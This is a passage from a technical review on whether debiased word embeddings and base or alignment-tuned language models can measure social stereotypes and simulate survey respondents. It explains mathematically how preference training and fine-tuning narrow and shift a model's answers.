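The clustering result probably overstates how much of the stereotype survives. The 1,000 words are the most extreme of about 26,000 and include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. Words about sport would cluster even if nobody thought of sport as male, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had meant to preserve such links. Professions are a better guide for a sociologist, and hard debiasing did more damage there. Squaring the correlations shows that a profession's neighbours accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the original gender readings before debiasing and 37 percent after.

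Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program trained on past hiring decisions could still pick up a preference for men from stereotyped words in a résumé, even if none of those words is closer to "he" than to "she". For a social scientist, the danger is in trusting the standard reading, w·g, which is zero for "nurse" by construction. A social scientist who trusted it would conclude that the stereotype had vanished from the news, when the algorithm had only removed the component that w·g measures.

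Debiasing can distort other measures less predictably. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, ran the Word Embedding Association Test on word2vec vectors before and after hard debiasing. The effect size for the association of men with careers and women with family fell only from 1.81 to between 1.55 and 1.59, depending on the word list that defined gender. For maths and the arts, it went from 1.00 to about −1.1, as if the corpus linked maths with women and the arts with men. Gonen and Goldberg, who used first names to represent the two genders, still found the usual association between men and maths in their debiased embedding. Someone who didn't know that an embedding had been debiased could therefore report a stereotype or its opposite, depending on small choices of procedure.

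### More thorough erasure

One reason so much survives is that debiasing targets only chosen word pairs. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that subtracting projections can be equivalent to training on a corpus in which the two words of each chosen pair are interchangeable. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the corpus's co-occurrence statistics exactly, and it requires removing every difference between the paired words, not just one principal component. Even then, a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more closely associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman" if that second pair was not chosen.

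The gender direction is also unstable. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, retrained GloVe after duplicating the sentences that contain "boy", which made the word more frequent without changing its contexts. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for "man" and "woman". Removing a direction that reflects word frequency before hard debiasing made the gender clusters harder to find. Word frequency can therefore distort the gender direction as well as the positions of words along it.

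*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) replaced hand-picked directions with learned ones. The method trains a linear classifier to separate male from female words, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains another on what is left, repeating this for 35 rounds. Afterwards, a linear classifier was right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100 percent to 0.31 percent. But a small neural network, which can detect nonlinear patterns, still classified 85.0 percent of the words correctly. The neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that this measure can mislead, since "chemist" may count as male only because it is near other scientific words that originally leaned male.

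Later projection methods made modest gains. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) matched the 35 rounds with a single projection, but a neural network still reached 81.6 percent afterwards. A gradient-based method in *Shielded Representations* (2023) lowered the neighbour correlation to 0.598.

Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, instead retrained an embedding against a second network trained to predict each word's gender reading, penalizing the embedding when the prediction succeeded. This cut clustering accuracy to 66 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for projection, but the corpus was one short book, *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of only 1,312 words. The method also requires the original corpus, which is not public for the Google News vectors.

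Work from 2026 has made the limits clearer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) relies mainly on LEACE, which hides an attribute from every linear classifier while changing the vectors as little as possible, though nonlinear classifiers may still recover it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to remove the nonlinear traces too, and track how much usefulness the vectors lose as erasure proceeds. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which erasure would remove the attribute completely and preserve everything else. One condition is that the attribute be statistically independent of everything worth keeping. Otherwise, they note, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible.

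Gender and occupation are strongly associated in ordinary text, and a sociologist of work wants to measure that association. The more thoroughly an embedding is debiased, the less useful it is for this purpose, because fewer traces remain from which a researcher might reconstruct the stereotype.

### What only the original can restore

In the toy example, debiasing would also move a word at (−0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 1, 0), where "nurse" ended up, although the two words had opposite gender readings. No calculation on the two debiased vectors can tell them apart. A researcher can only estimate the lost readings from other words, and this requires labels. Clustering produces two groups but does not identify which is female. Gonen and Goldberg took their labels from the ordinary embedding because the debiased one no longer shows them directly.

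Crowd workers could instead label a thousand words, about as many as the classifier needed, and first names still carry some gender information after hard debiasing. But the estimate for any other word would then depend on the words around it, so it would be least reliable for an occupation whose associations differ from those of similar occupations. The classifier also predicted only whether a strongly gendered word had been on the male or female side before debiasing. A historian who wants to know whether "librarian" was less associated with women in 1990 than in 1950 needs to measure the strength of that association. Present-day raters might also introduce their own stereotypes into measurements of a corpus from the 1920s.

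Keeping the original avoids all this and can take little space. The original vector of a neutral word is √(1 − r²) w′ + r g, where w′ is the rescaled debiased vector and r is the old gender reading. For "nurse", this gives 0.8 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 0, 0), or (0.6, 0.8, 0) again. A developer who publishes g and one extra number, r, for each neutral word lets researchers undo the neutralizing step exactly. Gender-neutral GloVe has a similar advantage in principle, since users can keep or drop the number that holds most of the gender information. Many aligned chat models, however, have no public base model to go back to.

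## How are simulated survey samples made, and do untuned models mirror the public?

Unlike a word embedding, a language model can distinguish between groups of writers, because each prediction depends on the words that come before it. After a passage in which a conservative farmer introduces himself, the model is more likely to produce opinions that conservative farmers hold. Silicon sampling uses this to simulate a survey. The method first succeeded with a base model, GPT-3, which is one reason social scientists suspect that tuning has made models less useful to them. But base models also misrepresent people, and tuning did not cause those errors.

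### From a respondent to a simulated answer

Lisa Argyle and her coauthors described how to make simulated survey samples in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They started with the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey that asks Americans about their politics and votes. They took up to ten characteristics from each respondent's answers, including race, gender, age, party, ideology, church attendance and state of residence, and used a template to turn these into a short first-person text. In a typical example from *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), a later study that used chat models, the speaker is a 53-year-old white woman who is slightly conservative, leans Republican and does not attend church.

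The researcher then adds a question. Since a base model only continues text, Argyle and her coauthors ended the prompt partway through a sentence about whom the person had voted for and looked up the probabilities of the two candidates' names. Suppose the model gives "Trump" 0.45 and "Clinton" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing 0.45 by their sum, 0.75, gives this simulated respondent a 60 percent chance of having voted for Trump. A researcher who can't see the probabilities, or who wants answers in full sentences, can have the model answer many times and count the results.

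Repeating this for every respondent produces one simulated person for each real one. It also corrects for who writes online, since the model no longer decides how many people of each kind are in the sample:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | description) × P(description)

The model supplies the first factor and the human survey supplies the second. In an invented example, a model gives rural speakers a 70 percent chance of voting Republican and urban speakers 30 percent. If urban writers produced four-fifths of its corpus, an average over that text would put the Republican share at 38 percent. Weighting the two groups equally, to match a population that is half rural, raises the share to 50 percent. However, weighting cannot help if the model is wrong about rural voters, perhaps because few of them wrote text in the corpus. The final step is therefore to compare the simulated answers with the human ones,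 both overall and within groups.

### What GPT-3 got right

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is long obsolete, and the studies that used it are now history. They remain important because the original model had not been through alignment tuning. Argyle and her coauthors simulated ANES respondents for three elections and compared the Republican share of the two-party vote:

| Election | Republican candidate | GPT-3 | ANES respondents |
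|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mitt Romney | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | Donald Trump | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | 47.2% | 41.2% |

They also counted each simulated person as a Republican voter if the probability of a Republican vote was above one half, and compared this with the real person's vote. The tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the tendencies behind two yes-or-no answers are related, was between 0.90 and 0.94 in all three years. The descriptions included party and ideology, from which almost anyone could guess most votes, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Independents who lean toward neither party were a harder test, and GPT-3 matched their votes poorly, especially in the 2020 election, which came after its training text ended.

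Two other experiments tested more of the conditions for algorithmic fidelity. In one, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged the lists without knowing their source. The first condition is that readers cannot tell human and GPT-3 texts apart. It held for these very short texts, as judges thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. The second condition is that readers can infer who is speaking. Judges correctly guessed the writer's party for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

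Argyle and her coauthors treated the vote predictions as evidence for the third condition, that answers follow from the description. To test the fourth, that answers relate to one another as they do in human data, they gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They measured the association between each pair of answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The simulated and human values differed by only 0.026 on average. But this was easier than simulating a whole questionnaire, since eleven of the twelve answers came from a real person.

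A model may also have read about the results of the surveys it is supposed to simulate. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) avoided this problem by asking GPT-3 about COVID-19, which emerged after the model's training text ended in October 2019. Each prompt introduced either a strong conservative who had voted for Trump or a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton. It then mentioned the pandemic and one of 49 controversies, such as whether masks should be mandatory, and usually ended with words like "I believe this is a". Variations in wording brought the total to 358 prompts, and GPT-3 completed each one 500 times. The researchers scored the 179,000 completions by whether their embeddings were closer to those of phrases like "good idea" or those of phrases like "bad idea".

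In 84 percent of cases, the gap between simulated liberals and conservatives had the same direction as in surveys of real Americans. That direction was not obvious in advance, because research cited by Kozlowski and colleagues links conservatism to fear of contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. GPT-3's errors were sometimes consistent. Its simulated conservatives were more supportive than its liberals of requiring proof of vaccination to board a plane or enter a bar. On schools, its liberals were more favourable than its conservatives both to keeping them open and to closing them.

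Random guessing would get the direction right half the time, and getting the direction right does not mean getting the size of the gap right. The prompts also described only committed partisans, so the study offers little evidence about moderates. Still, it suggests that a base model can contain enough information about political outlooks to extend them to an unfamiliar issue. Tuning might damage this kind of information.

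### When the answer depends on its letter

GPT-3 predicted partisan positions well when it could finish a sentence. In pilot tests by Kozlowski and colleagues, it did markedly worse when it had to choose from fixed answers. Yet most survey questions have fixed answers, and researchers often present these to a model as options A, B, C and so on, then compare the token probabilities of the letters.

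In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey in this format. The models, both base and aligned, ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Every model tended to favour particular letters, especially A, and the smaller ones often chose A almost regardless of the question.

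To correct for a model's bias toward particular option letters, researchers ask the question with the options in every possible order and average the results. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 whatever answer it stands for. If the question is whether a woman has given birth in the past year, the simulated birth rate is 70 percent when A means "yes" and 30 percent when A means "no". The average is 50 percent, which shows that the model assigns the two answers equal probability once the effect of the letter is removed. The great majority of real respondents answer no.

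The base models behaved much like this invented one. After the correction, their answers were close to an even split on nearly every question, whatever the model's size and however lopsided the census figures were. Aligned models' answers varied more between questions but were not consistently closer to the census. Tuning clearly helped only the largest models, those above 70 billion parameters. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

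These results also cast doubt on claims about which groups a model represents. A model that answers at random will seem to agree most with the group whose answers are most evenly spread across the options. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and coauthors found that base models best matched people who were politically moderate, had low incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups had the most evenly spread answers on that survey, so the match does not necessarily reflect whose writing was in the training text.

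Base models may still contain information about the public that the main test missed. The test did not describe a respondent, so it measured a model's default answers rather than the answers of a silicon sample. It also asked for personal facts, such as whether someone has health insurance, and how often people state these online rarely matches how common they are. Together with GPT-3's better results on unfinished sentences, this suggests that lettered options are a poor way to get information out of a base model, particularly a small one. A comparison that uses only this format could make tuning look harmless, because the base model would seem to have had little information about the public to begin with.

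### Written by a group or about it

Researchers use first-person descriptions to make a model talk like members of a group, but people seldom mention their race or eyesight when giving an opinion on immigration. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that text that does mention an identity may well have been written by an outsider. A model prompted with "a blind person" may then produce what sighted people imagine blind people think. Anthis and colleagues raise a similar concern, that mentioning a person's race could steer a model toward the style of a blog post about race.

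To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people and collected answers for 16 identities, both from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. They then used six measures of similarity to compare four models' answers with both sets. On the question of what life is like for someone with that identity, the models' answers as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

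The effect depended on the task. When the models judged whether a phrase was toxic, for example, they were no closer to the imitations, partly because identity made little difference to the answers. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved answers closer to those of real Black men, but Anthis and colleagues warn that Americans also tend to link such names with lower income and criminal records.

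Wang and colleagues also argue that training erases differences within groups, such as those between Black and White women, because it rewards a model for producing the more likely text. This argument is weaker, because next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, including those of rare opinions. Flattening could still happen because a model learns too little about small subgroups, or because some settings for generating text favour the most likely tokens. Raising the temperature setting, which makes less likely tokens more common, reduced the flattening but did not remove it.

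All four models in these experiments were tuned to follow instructions or to chat, so the results cannot show whether the models' flatness came from the training corpus or from tuning. The argument about outsiders applies more directly to base models because it concerns who wrote the training text.

More recent work still finds that accuracy differs between groups. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 identity groups. The models rated marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and rated straight White men more positively. The gap between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline taken from variation within the human data. Some of the gap may come from people's reluctance to rate a stranger negatively, but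 a researcher trying to reproduce the survey with these models would still get inaccurate results.

### Narrow answers that change without notice

In 2023, a team of political scientists tried silicon sampling with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, an aligned model. They described 7,530 ANES respondents to it and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly each would feel toward 16 groups. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient test, and the simulated averages ranked the groups in roughly the same order as the human ones.

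The simulated answers, however, varied far less than those of real people. The team measured polarization as how much more warmly partisans feel toward their own party than toward the other. The standard deviation of this gap was 31.4 among the ANES respondents but 16.1 among the simulated ones. The simulated sample also exaggerated how much polarization had grown since 2012. Someone who used the simulation to plan a human survey would have concluded that 33 partisans were enough to detect this growth with near certainty, but a calculation from the human data gives almost ten times as many.

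The simulation was less accurate at reproducing how people's characteristics relate to their attitudes. The team ran the same regressions on both datasets, predicting the ratings from age, race, income, party and other characteristics. The datasets differed significantly on 48 percent of the coefficients, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A sociologist using the simulated data would therefore have got the direction of roughly one relationship in seven backwards.

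The team also ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers were much like April's, but in July, after OpenAI updated the model, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were somewhat cooler. Outsiders could not tell whether new preference training or new text caused the change. Researchers can avoid such changes by using a model whose parameters they can download and keep, whether base or aligned. The low variance is harder to interpret because the team had no base version of ChatGPT for comparison.

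Newer models still have these problems. In a white paper quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight found errors of 4 to 23 percentage points in simulated polls on approval of Trump and on voting intentions. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. About 3 percent of people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did. Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people, but Shor, Kennedy and Austin reached similar conclusions in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026). They tested 18 models against a large American election survey and found big differences between models, weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

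### Do larger base models do better?

Some researchers still use base models for this work. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) used five, each with at least 24 billion parameters, and replaced the short description with a life story, often more than 20,000 tokens long. Until recently, it was unclear whether base models would improve with size.

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 base models that shared an architecture and a web corpus but differed in size and training computation. The models predicted how narrowly defined groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, what people chose in psychology experiments, and how participants in a long-running American study answered in 2019, given their earlier answers going back to 1986. Error fell steadily on all three tasks as computation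 increased. Computation accounted for 85 percent of the variation in error on the opinion task and 97 percent on the experiments.

This is the best evidence so far that base models learn about public opinion just by predicting text. But what they learn depends on who the text covers. Ziems, Held and colleagues also tested 35 larger base models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and scored each one's general ability using standard benchmarks. This score accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how well models simulated Canadians, but only 8 percent for people in Myanmar and 6 percent for Pakistanis, so a model with better general ability is not necessarily better at simulating Pakistanis. The link between general ability and simulation accuracy tended to be closer for places whose largest cities appeared more often in a sample of the web corpus, with a correlation of 0.7.

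The remaining errors are large. The study measured them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two response distributions are identical:

D = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of people who gave an answer and q is the model's probability for it. The lowest average divergence of any model was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. With natural logarithms, a model that assigns a 60 percent probability to agreement when 90 percent of people agree has a divergence of about 0.23. If it assigns 44 percent, the divergence is about 0.47.

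Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times more computation could bring the divergence for Myanmar close to zero. That seems too optimistic, because it assumes that each tenfold increase in computation removes the same amount of error. If each increase instead removes the same proportion, as in the power law they use to introduce their method, the same slope would reduce the divergence only from 0.48 to about 0.16. Nor could it reach zero, because some groups contain as few as 30 respondents, and chance variation in a sample that small adds about 0.05 for a question with four options. They advise treating their extrapolations as rough magnitudes.

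Scale helped less with some kinds of behaviour. At least a third of the psychology experiments showed little prospect of improvement with larger models, including some on risk aversion and on how people apply what they learned in one task to a related one. When Ziems and colleagues trained models of several sizes directly on human choices in five of the weakest cases, larger models did significantly better than smaller ones in only one. In the long-running American study, the best model predicted 65 percent of the 2019 answers correctly, and gaining another five percentage points would take an estimated thousand times more computation. Aligned models also have much room for improvement. The best score on *SimBench*, a collection of 20 simulation datasets, was 40.8 out of 100.

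### What to compare an aligned model with

An aligned model may fail to match a survey for reasons other than tuning. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible causes: the task may be beyond any language model, it may be beyond this particular model, alignment may interfere with something the model could otherwise do, or the researcher may have written a poor prompt. Only the third is damage from tuning, so the proper baseline for measuring that damage is the base model's own error.

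Suppose 30 percent of a population agrees with a statement, and the estimate is 42 percent from the base model and 10 percent from the aligned model. The aligned model is off by 20 percentage points, but the base model was already off by 12, so tuning added 8. If the aligned model's estimate had been 35 percent, tuning would have changed the answer but reduced the error to 5 points. Researchers can also subtract the base model's error from the aligned model's for the spread of answers and the relations between them. They should do this separately for each group, because an average can hide a large loss of accuracy for a small group.

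Using one prompt format for both base and aligned models can put either at a disadvantage, because a base model is suited to completing an unfinished sentence and an aligned model to following a direct instruction. A careful study would test both models with the same prompts and also with the format that works best for each, varying the order of the answer options. It would also report how well an even split across the options matches the human data. If a base model does no better than the even split, tuning has little accuracy to destroy, so the most informative tests use populations and questions on which the base model clearly beats the even split.

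## Why does alignment tuning narrow and shift a model's answers?

A base model learns to give each answer about as often as its training text does. Alignment tuning instead makes preferred answers more likely. This can narrow the distribution of answers, so that fewer of them take up most of the probability, and can shift it toward whatever developers or their raters prefer. A short formula shows how preference training does both. But researchers who followed open models through each stage of training found that much of the narrowing had happened before preference training began.

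### Two ways to miss a distribution

Suppose that 60 percent of the people who write about a question answer A and 40 percent answer B. A base model that hardly ever predicts B incurs a large penalty each time B turns up in the text. Its average penalty is the entropy of the human answers, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p ÷ q), which Ziems and colleagues used to measure simulation error. Training therefore works by lowering this divergence, known as the forward KL. Exchanging p, the share of people who give an answer, and q, the model's probability for it, gives the reverse KL:

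reverse KL = Σ q log(q ÷ p)

The forward KL weights each error by how often people give the answer, so it is large when a model omits a common one. The reverse KL weights each error by how often the model gives the answer, so it is large when a model produces answers that people never give, but omissions add little to it. If 60 percent of people answer A and 40 percent answer B, a model that answers A 99 percent of the time has a forward KL of 1.18 and a reverse KL of 0.46, using natural logarithms. If the model never answers B, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL rises only to 0.51.

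In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model's answers narrow because preference training gives it a narrow target. A common explanation is that the reverse KL term usually included in preference training favours a single peak, but they argue that this intuition does not carry over to language models. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when a model matches its target exactly, and a flexible model can get close to that by minimizing either one. The choice between them matters mainly for simple models that cannot match the target.

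### How preference training tilts the answers

In its standard form, preference training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J = Σ q(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ q(y) log(q(y) ÷ p(y))

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, q(y) is its new probability, and p(y) is now its probability in the base model. The second sum is the reverse KL between the new model and the base model. A larger β shrinks the penalty, which weakens the pull toward the base model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses this convention. Many other papers, including the one by GX-Chen and colleagues, multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β strengthens the pull.

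To find the best q, consider moving a tiny amount of probability to answer y. Per unit moved, J changes by r(y) − (1/β)(log(q(y) ÷ p(y)) + 1). If this quantity were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability between them would increase J, so at the maximum it must be the same for every answer. That makes log(q(y) ÷ p(y)) equal to βr(y) plus a constant, and therefore:

q(y) = p(y) exp(βr(y)) ÷ Z

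Z is the sum of p(y) exp(βr(y)) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum.

Suppose the base model answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and A's reward is higher by 0.5. At β = 1, A's weight grows from 0.60 to 0.60 × e^0.5, or 0.99, while B's stays at 0.40. A's share is then 0.99 ÷ 1.39, or 71 percent. The same calculation for other values, and for the case where B has the higher reward, gives:

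| β | A's share if A has the higher reward | A's share if B has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 48% |
| 4 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1% |

When A has the higher reward, it remains the majority view and the minority view almost vanishes. When B has the higher reward, the majority view almost vanishes, and a researcher who tabulated the model's answers would report near-unanimous support for a position that most writers reject. The two answers switch order where β times the reward difference equals log(p(A) ÷ p(B)), which here is at β = 0.81. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small simulated model with two good answers, its preference switched between the settings on either side of the predicted value.

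In practice, β can be large. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used a penalty weight of 0.05, or a β of 20, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. At that value, a reward difference of 0.5 would leave B with about one answer in 33,000. However, reward models score on different scales, so β alone does not show how strongly training shifts a model's answers, and training may stop well before the optimum.

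*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves every answer the base model allows with a probability above zero, and describes this as preventing collapse. That guarantee is of little use in a survey, because with β = 10 and A favoured, a silicon sample of 1,000 respondents would contain only four or five who answer B.

The formula also implies that preference training preserves the base model's ratio between two answers if their rewards are equal, because the exponential terms cancel. This holds for any value of β. If training gave equal rewards to two political opinions, a 60–40 split between them would stay 60–40.

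Tuning also distorts comparisons between groups. For example, a base model might have simulated farmers agree with a statement 80 percent of the time and simulated students 30 percent. If tuning favours disagreement by 0.5 at β = 4 for both groups, agreement falls to 35 percent among the farmers and 5 percent among the students. The same reward moves the farmers by 45 percentage points and the students by 25, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30. At β = 10 the gap would be about 2 points, and a sociologist would see almost no difference between the groups.

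### Where reward differences come from

A modest majority among raters can produce a reward difference of 0.5. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If d is 0.5, raters prefer A in 62 percent of comparisons. At β = 4, that is enough for the model to give A in 92 percent of its answers. Raters may also favor A without holding that opinion, because they compare whole responses and may prefer the one that sounds more polite or better informed.

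Raters also seem to like ordinary text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological findings that people prefer what is familiar and easy to process. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers then tested whether the response that a base model found more probable also had a higher rating for overall helpfulness. They modelled the reward as:

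r(y) = true quality + α log p(y)

If typicality made no difference, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 using one large base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, each with a margin of 0.07.

With this reward in the formula for q, two equally good answers get new probabilities proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + αβ. With α = 0.57 and β = 4, the exponent is 3.28, and a 60–40 split becomes 79–21 even though no rater has a view on A or B. At β = 10 it becomes 94–6. These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues measured average probability per token across long responses, not the probability of a single survey answer. Some of what they call bias could also be sound judgement, since typical text may be clearer, and clarity is a part of helpfulness that a correctness rating misses. The effect on the distribution would be the same either way. But typicality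 alone can only strengthen the base model's leading answer, so it cannot explain a shift away from the majority view.

To explain that, researchers need to know which opinions reward models favour. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models from 2023 on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. It converted each model's scores for the possible answers into a distribution and compared this with the responses of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the models' rankings of the groups by closeness of match were fairly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) and barely correlated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The closest matches were with people from the American South who had less formal education, while some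 religious groups and people with more extreme ideologies ranked lower.

If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the conversion produces a nearly even distribution, which resembles whichever group is most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this artefact in base models. Here it could make reward models resemble less educated Southerners even if tuning doesn't teach a model their opinions, and it could also make the seven reward models appear to agree with one another. Elle also argues that reward models that rank answers in the same order will have the same effect in training. Under the formula for q, this holds only when β is very large, because otherwise the size of the differences between scores matters too.

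Other results from the study suggest that the direction of the shift is hard to predict. The reward models differed in the biases they showed on two tests of social stereotypes. Prompts that asked for a particular group's preferences did not reliably bring the scores closer to those preferences. Two developers could therefore start from the same base model and end up with aligned models that misrepresent the public in different ways.

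### One answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards. Like base training, it minimizes the forward KL, so in principle it could preserve a 60–40 split. But web text contains many people's answers to the same question, while a fine-tuning dataset often has only one response per prompt. Dierking and colleagues note that a model then minimizes its penalty by giving that response with probability one. To keep the split, developers would have to collect many answers to each contested question in the proportions in which people give them, which they have no reason to do when building an assistant.

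Fine-tuning datasets seldom include the questions that survey researchers ask, but the training can still affect a model's answers to them. To test how far such effects spread, Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions in which each of two options expresses one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose only one side. After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose that side on nearly all of the questions kept out of training, including questions about work and family, two areas entirely absent from the training data. The models also took the trained side more often when they answered in their own words, and became harder to steer toward the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO had similar effects in the models the researchers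 tried them on.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a general leaning from narrow examples. A developer who trains a model to recommend equal treatment in thousands of workplace scenarios might also change its answer to a survey question about women in politics. Because the experiment was deliberately one-sided, it does not show how far commercial tuning moves a model.

Refusal training adds an answer that survey respondents rarely give in the same form. Suppose a base model declines to answer 1 percent of the time and splits the rest 60–40 between A and B. If the reward for declining is higher by 2 than the reward for either answer, then at β = 4 the tuned model declines 97 percent of the time. The remaining 3 percent still divide 60–40, so with enough samples, a researcher could discard the refusals and recover the split. But if raters also dislike A because it sounds offensive,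 training will shift the remaining answers toward B. Reading the token probabilities of A and B avoids the refusals but does not correct that shift.

Refusals may explain less of these changes than their visibility suggests. When models in the one-sided experiment failed to take an assigned perspective, they could identify the answer that matched it in only a small share of cases. However, the added training contained no examples of refusals, so this is weak evidence about models trained heavily to decline sensitive requests.

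### Where the narrowing occurs

Early research focused on RLHF. Kirk and colleagues used the now-obsolete LLaMA 7B to generate 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. After RLHF, the model's summaries of a given text were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A third measure, based on how often the outputs contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also found none, perhaps because the measures suited short texts better than long ones. The study did not compare RLHF with the base model, so it could not show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

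Newer work can answer this because the Olmo 3 developers released their models at every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters. They descend from one base model in three lineages. The developers trained the Think models on about 2.3 million worked-out solutions from just two other models. They trained the Instruct models on responses from a wider range of sources, and trained the RL-Zero models by reinforcement learning alone. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers generated 16 outputs and measured how much they differed in meaning, using the average distance between their embeddings. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

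| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all the loss of diversity came at supervised fine-tuning when the data was narrow, but DPO accounted for a substantial part when the data was broader. The developers started the Instruct lineage from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, so diversity had already fallen by 62 percent before it rose again with training on more varied responses. This suggests that broader data can undo some narrowing, but it does not show how a base model would respond to the broader data alone.

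The models lost diversity in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, the final Think model used a far more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were much more alike, which someone skimming the outputs could easily miss. Some of the loss was an improvement, because it came from removing wrong answers to programming tasks. In one set of programming problems, the loss shrank by more than 90 percent when the researchers compared only correct solutions. Questions about values have no wrong answers to remove, and the Think models lost the most diversity on these, with a fall of 78 percent on prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics.

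When the researchers made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, accuracy fell on hard tasks but the final answers remained about as uniform. The narrowing therefore comes from the learned parameters rather than from the written reasoning.

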